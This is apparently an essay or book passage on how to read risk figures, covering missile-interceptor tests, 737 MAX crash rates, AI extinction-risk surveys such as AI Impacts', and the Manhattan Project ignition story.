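By the usual 95% standard, the perfect record of three hits in three tests rules out only a true success rate below about 37%. It is still some evidence that the system has improved, because three hits are 4.4 times as likely with a 90% success rate as with a 55% rate. The agency could reasonably ignore the older tests if its engineers have since fixed the faults that caused the failures. But The New Republic notes that the 44 interceptors now deployed carry several versions of the device and its rocket, so a successful test of one version is weaker evidence about the others.

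The film's 61% is ambiguous too. If it is the chance that a *single* interceptor hits, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.39² = 85%, and the chance that both miss is 15%. If it is the chance that the *pair* stops the missile, the chance that both miss is 39%, and each interceptor has only a 1 − √0.39 = 38% chance of hitting. Only the second reading is close to a coin toss. Independence is doubtful, because the failure to separate had already happened in three real tests, and a design fault that disables one interceptor may disable the next.

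Grego would also ask, "effectiveness against what?" In 2003 a Pentagon official predicted that the system would be about 90% effective, before anyone had tested more than prototypes. When asked about this figure, the head of the agency replied that a lot of things go into effectiveness and that "Everybody can be right." None of the 20 tests included the decoys and other tricks that a capable enemy would use. According to the physicists' report, the target in every successful test was brightly sunlit against a dark background. The 55% is therefore the success rate under easy conditions. It fits the film fairly well, since the film's attacker sends one missile without decoys, but Grego thinks a real attack would be harder to stop.

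The number of warheads matters as much as their quality. Suppose the system really does have an 85% chance of stopping any one warhead, and an enemy launches 10. A general who counts warheads will expect to stop eight or nine and may call the defence 85% effective. But the chance of stopping all 10 is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so anyone who regards the loss of a single city as a failure should put the chance of failure at about 80%. Markey sensibly asked the Pentagon to list its "successes, near-successes and failures", which would let readers apply their own definition.

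In the small-chance argument, the failure in premise 1 has to be the same event as the catastrophe in premise 2. A 39% chance that the interceptors fail does not imply a 39% chance of losing Chicago, because the interceptors matter only if somebody attacks. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a year, the yearly chance of losing the city is 0.001 × 0.39, or about 0.04%, which may still be unacceptable.

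### Per hour, per flight or per fleet

Even when everyone agrees that a failure means a fatal crash, the probability depends on the unit of exposure. For example, according to the House Transportation Committee, the FAA projected after the first 737 MAX crash that an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further crashes in about 30 years if Boeing never corrected the software.

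Converting this into an hourly rate requires an assumption about how much the aircraft fly. If all 4,800 fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 4,800 × 3,000 × 30 = 432 million hours. With the more exact figure of 15.4 crashes, the rate is 15.4 ÷ 432 million, or about 3.6 × 10^-8 crashes per hour.

| Exposure unit | Risk from the uncorrected software |
|---|---|
| One flight hour | One chance in 28 million |
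| One two-hour flight | One chance in 14 million |
| One aircraft for a year | One chance in about 9,400 |
| One aircraft for 30 years | One chance in about 310 |
| The whole fleet for a year | About 0.5 crashes |
| The whole fleet for 30 years | 15.4 crashes |

Every row describes the same danger. A passenger might shrug at the first row, and no regulator could accept the last.

Though small by everyday standards, the hourly figure is about 36 times aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour for a single catastrophic failure condition. It would still be 24 times the limit if the fleet flew for 45 years instead of 30, and 71 times the limit if the fleet averaged only half as many aircraft over the 30 years.

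About one airline passenger in eight million died in a crash between 2008 and 2018, from all causes, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, quoted in a column by an unnamed writer that was reposted in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *MAX Oppdatering* (2019). At one in 14 million per flight, this defect alone would have increased that risk by more than half.

The FAA itself uses two units, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same defect. The draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* works through an invented case in which the control box for an airliner's entertainment screens sometimes short-circuits. The calculation runs as follows:

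1. The fleet has had nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, a rate of 1.04 × 10^-6 per hour.
2. One of the nine burned through its case. Engineers guess that one such burn in 20 would start a fire nobody could control, and that nine such fires in 10 would bring the aircraft down. The chance that a short circuit causes a crash is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005.
3. A crash of this kind kills 68% of the people on board. The risk to one person is 1.04 × 10^-6 × 0.005 × 0.68 = 3.5 × 10^-9 per hour. The guideline is 10^-7, so the defect passes easily.
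4. The fleet will fly another 8.5 million hours or so before it retires. Over that time the expected number of crashes, with each one counted by the share of people it kills, is 0.03. The guideline is 0.02, so the defect fails.

Both results are correct because the two figures limit different risks. The hourly figure protects each passenger from an unusually dangerous flight. The fleet figure limits the total number of disasters a known fault may cause, so a fault in 1,000 aircraft needs attention sooner than the same fault in 10.

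The guess about fires shows how uncertain the inputs can be. The handbook's text puts the chance that a burn leads to an uncontrollable fire at one in 20, but the accompanying worksheet gives one in four. The larger figure would multiply both results by five, though in this case the defect would still pass the hourly guideline and fail the fleet guideline.

False precision can be harmful. A worksheet published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives the projected deaths from the uncorrected 737 MAX as 2,920.9, but the FAA could not forecast three decades of accidents to a tenth of a person.

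Barnett thought the projection was too low by a factor of at least 24. By March 2019 the MAX had crashed twice in about two years, with an average of 200 aircraft in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, that is two crashes in 1.2 million hours, or 1.7 × 10^-6 per hour, 47 times the rate implied by the FAA's projection. Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the lowest rate reasonably compatible with them is about 2 × 10^-7 per hour, more than five times the FAA's. Barnett also counted the second crash, which FAA engineers could not have known about in December 2018.

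Those engineers had to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying until Boeing corrected the software, so the relevant period was neither one hour nor 30 years. According to the column, the FAA reasoned that the risk would stay below 2% if the correction took 200 days and 300 aircraft were in service. The hourly rate above gives almost the same answer, since those aircraft would fly about 490,000 hours and 490,000 × 3.6 × 10^-8 is roughly 1.8%. At Barnett's rate, the expected number of crashes in the same 200 days would be about 0.8. The FAA chose a suitable exposure unit for its decision, but the rate it used was probably far too low.

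Warnings about AI often give no time period, or the period changes when others repeat them. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk, in an attack on such figures, restates this as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, but 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. The restatement keeps the 10% figure but more than doubles the yearly risk.

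### What a p(doom) measures

The 55% for interceptors is a frequency that anyone can check by counting the tests, whereas Hubinger's figure is a credence. Shendruk lists other well-known people's p(doom) estimates to show how much these credences vary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that his is above zero. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10–25%, and Yudkowsky more than 95%. She also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

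These estimates differ so much that most of these people must be badly wrong, but the spread doesn't show which. A credence can be better or worse even if it isn't a frequency. If a forecaster says "10%" about 200 events and about 20 of them happen, people have some reason to trust her next 10%. Nobody can check her estimate of extinction this way, so people have to judge it by her record on other questions and the reasons she gives.

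Survey results that combine many credences are easy to misread. In "38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance", the 38% is a frequency and the 10% is a credence. Surveying more researchers makes the frequency more exact but doesn't test the credence.

### What AI Impacts asked

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the group invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

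All participants were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three questions differed in the cause or the period.

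| Question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median, both years | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655 | 5% (2023 only) | 41% |

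On the general question, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three direct questions as "greater than" 10% in one passage and "at least" 10% elsewhere. The difference matters because many people choose round numbers. For the question about control, the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%, because the median would otherwise have been above 10%.

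Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet in both years, the median estimate was twice as high for the question that specified loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as in Carroll's experiments with elections.

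The survey contains a larger inconsistency of the same kind. Participants' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every *occupation*, which is nearly the same achievement, the date was 2116. These are poor forecasts, even if participants reported them honestly, because the change in wording shifted the date by almost 70 years.

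### How others retold the answers

Harris and Raskin's claim that half the engineers gave a 10% chance of a crash was close to the 2022 figures, since 48% gave at least 10% on the general question and the median on the question about control was 10%. But they replaced researchers who had published at a conference with engineers who had built the aircraft. They also turned a question with no deadline into one about a single flight, and changed the outcome from "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to a crash that kills everyone on board.

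Newspapers did something similar with the 2023 results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median of widely scattered answers, and nobody knows how many participants were thinking of literal extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that some of them mentioned other disasters in their comments, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, that may also be a catastrophe, but an expected-loss calculation has to treat it separately from eight billion deaths.

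### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and that some asked participants to assume machines would surpass people at everything. He is right that the general question made this assumption. The three direct questions did not, and participants' answers to them were similar or higher.

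Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the survey question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. His objection is harder to answer because it amounts to Shue's demand for a known mechanism, which a percentage alone can't meet. Dietterich likewise doubted that most participants were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their answers.

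Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. About 15% of those invited responded in 2023. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suggested that junior people, who get less email, would be over-represented. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts has fairly good answers to the charge of bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%. Grace and colleagues report that seniority also made little difference. An excess of AI safety enthusiasts therefore can't explain the median,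 though the survey may have missed people who stayed away for other reasons.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In another study, led by Ezra Karger, some people first read examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, a difference that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

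Grace replies that somebody who believed in a chance of one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to other people's or slightly higher. These are reasons to doubt that people who answer 5% mean one in 20 million. But if answers can move that far, many people may not have had a definite credence before someone asked.

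Surveys of other groups give lower figures. Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other predictions. Some of the gap between 0.38% and the 5% in Grace's survey may be disagreement, and some comes from Karger's team asking about a narrower outcome and a shorter period.

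All these figures are now at least three years old. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote the FAQ, which was after the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025. She says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates and respond with more dedicated analysis, not act on the exact numbers. Her best argument for collecting them is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys proved this false.

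### Three in a million

A much older number shows how a degree of belief can come to look like a measurement. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb research in Chicago, had to decide whether the work could continue.

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton years later and published her account in 1959. She reported that he had resolved to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive when he made the decision, so a three-in-a-million chance amounts to an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting anyone born later.

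Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, rejected the story in 1976. He wrote that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities because it was impossible. The physicists had compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses would always be greater. A calculation like this shows whether a reaction can sustain itself and doesn't produce a probability such as three in a million.

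Buck's account also uses the number both as the highest risk Compton would accept (premise 4) and as very nearly the risk he was told he faced (premise 1). It would be a remarkable coincidence if an independent estimate fell just below his limit. Compton may have chosen a limit and heard that the danger was smaller, and the two may have merged in his memory or in Buck's article.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

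Bethe's answer leaves one source of doubt, which is that the physicists could have made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to include this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

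The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose a physicist in 1945 accepted Bethe's conclusion, so that P(X | A) was zero. She might still have thought there was one chance in 1,000 of a serious error in the calculation, and three chances in 1,000 that the bomb would ignite the air if there was such an error. Her credence in disaster should then have been 0 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.001, which is three in a million. There is no sign that Compton reached his number this way, but the example shows that "impossible" and "three in a million" need not conflict, because someone can accept that the physics rules out disaster and still allow for a mistake in the physics.

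Such errors happen. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

The chance that an analysis is flawed matters most when the risk it estimates is tiny. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the estimate. Refining the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. A second, independent argument for safety would reduce it far more, because if each argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

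The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), because somebody has to guess how likely X is if the argument fails. A mistake in a proof that sneezing is harmless would not make sneezing dangerous. Without some reason to fear the outcome, such as a plausible mechanism, this term should be extremely small, and the formula does not support Pascal's mugger.

The same formula applies to alarming arguments, where it usually lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone. A critic thinks the argument is 20% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 1% without it. His credence should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 11%. He can consider the argument probably wrong and still end up close to Hubinger's estimate. For his own estimate to fall below 2%, he would have to give the argument no more than about a 2% chance of being sound.

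### Deciding with a vague number

These ambiguities are good reasons to ask what somebody means by "a 10% chance of doom", but not to treat the risk as zero. As Shue observed about climate change, an unknown probability is not necessarily small. If a doctor can say only that a woman's lump has between a 2% and a 20% chance of being cancer, she should still have the biopsy, because it is worth having even at 2%.

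Whether a vague estimate is good enough therefore depends on the decision, as two hypothetical policies illustrate. Strict safety tests would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth but delay useful medicines enough to cause 1 million deaths. A long ban on more capable systems would halve the risk but delay medicines enough to cause 100 million deaths. The table counts only the eight billion people now alive and, for simplicity, treats each estimate as the chance that they all die.

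| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths the tests prevent | Expected deaths the ban prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 million | 40 | 200 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | 15 million |
| 5% | 40 million | 200 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 400 million |
| 95% | 760 million | 3.8 billion |

Judged by expected deaths, the tests are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and Yudkowsky's of 95% both exceed that threshold, so people who disagree widely about p(doom) could all support the tests. The ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. The case for it therefore depends much more on the estimate, and a superforecaster and a typical participant in Grace's survey would reach opposite conclusions.

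Neither policy is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is one in 20 million. If someone gives that figure 90% credence and gives the remaining 10% to the 5% estimate, her overall credence in catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.00000005 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. That is enough to justify the tests but not the ban. Even a modest credence in the higher estimate keeps the risk from being negligible, because that estimate accounts for nearly all of the total.

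With these assumptions, neither decision depends on whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but evidence that could distinguish 1% from 5% would settle whether to impose the ban.
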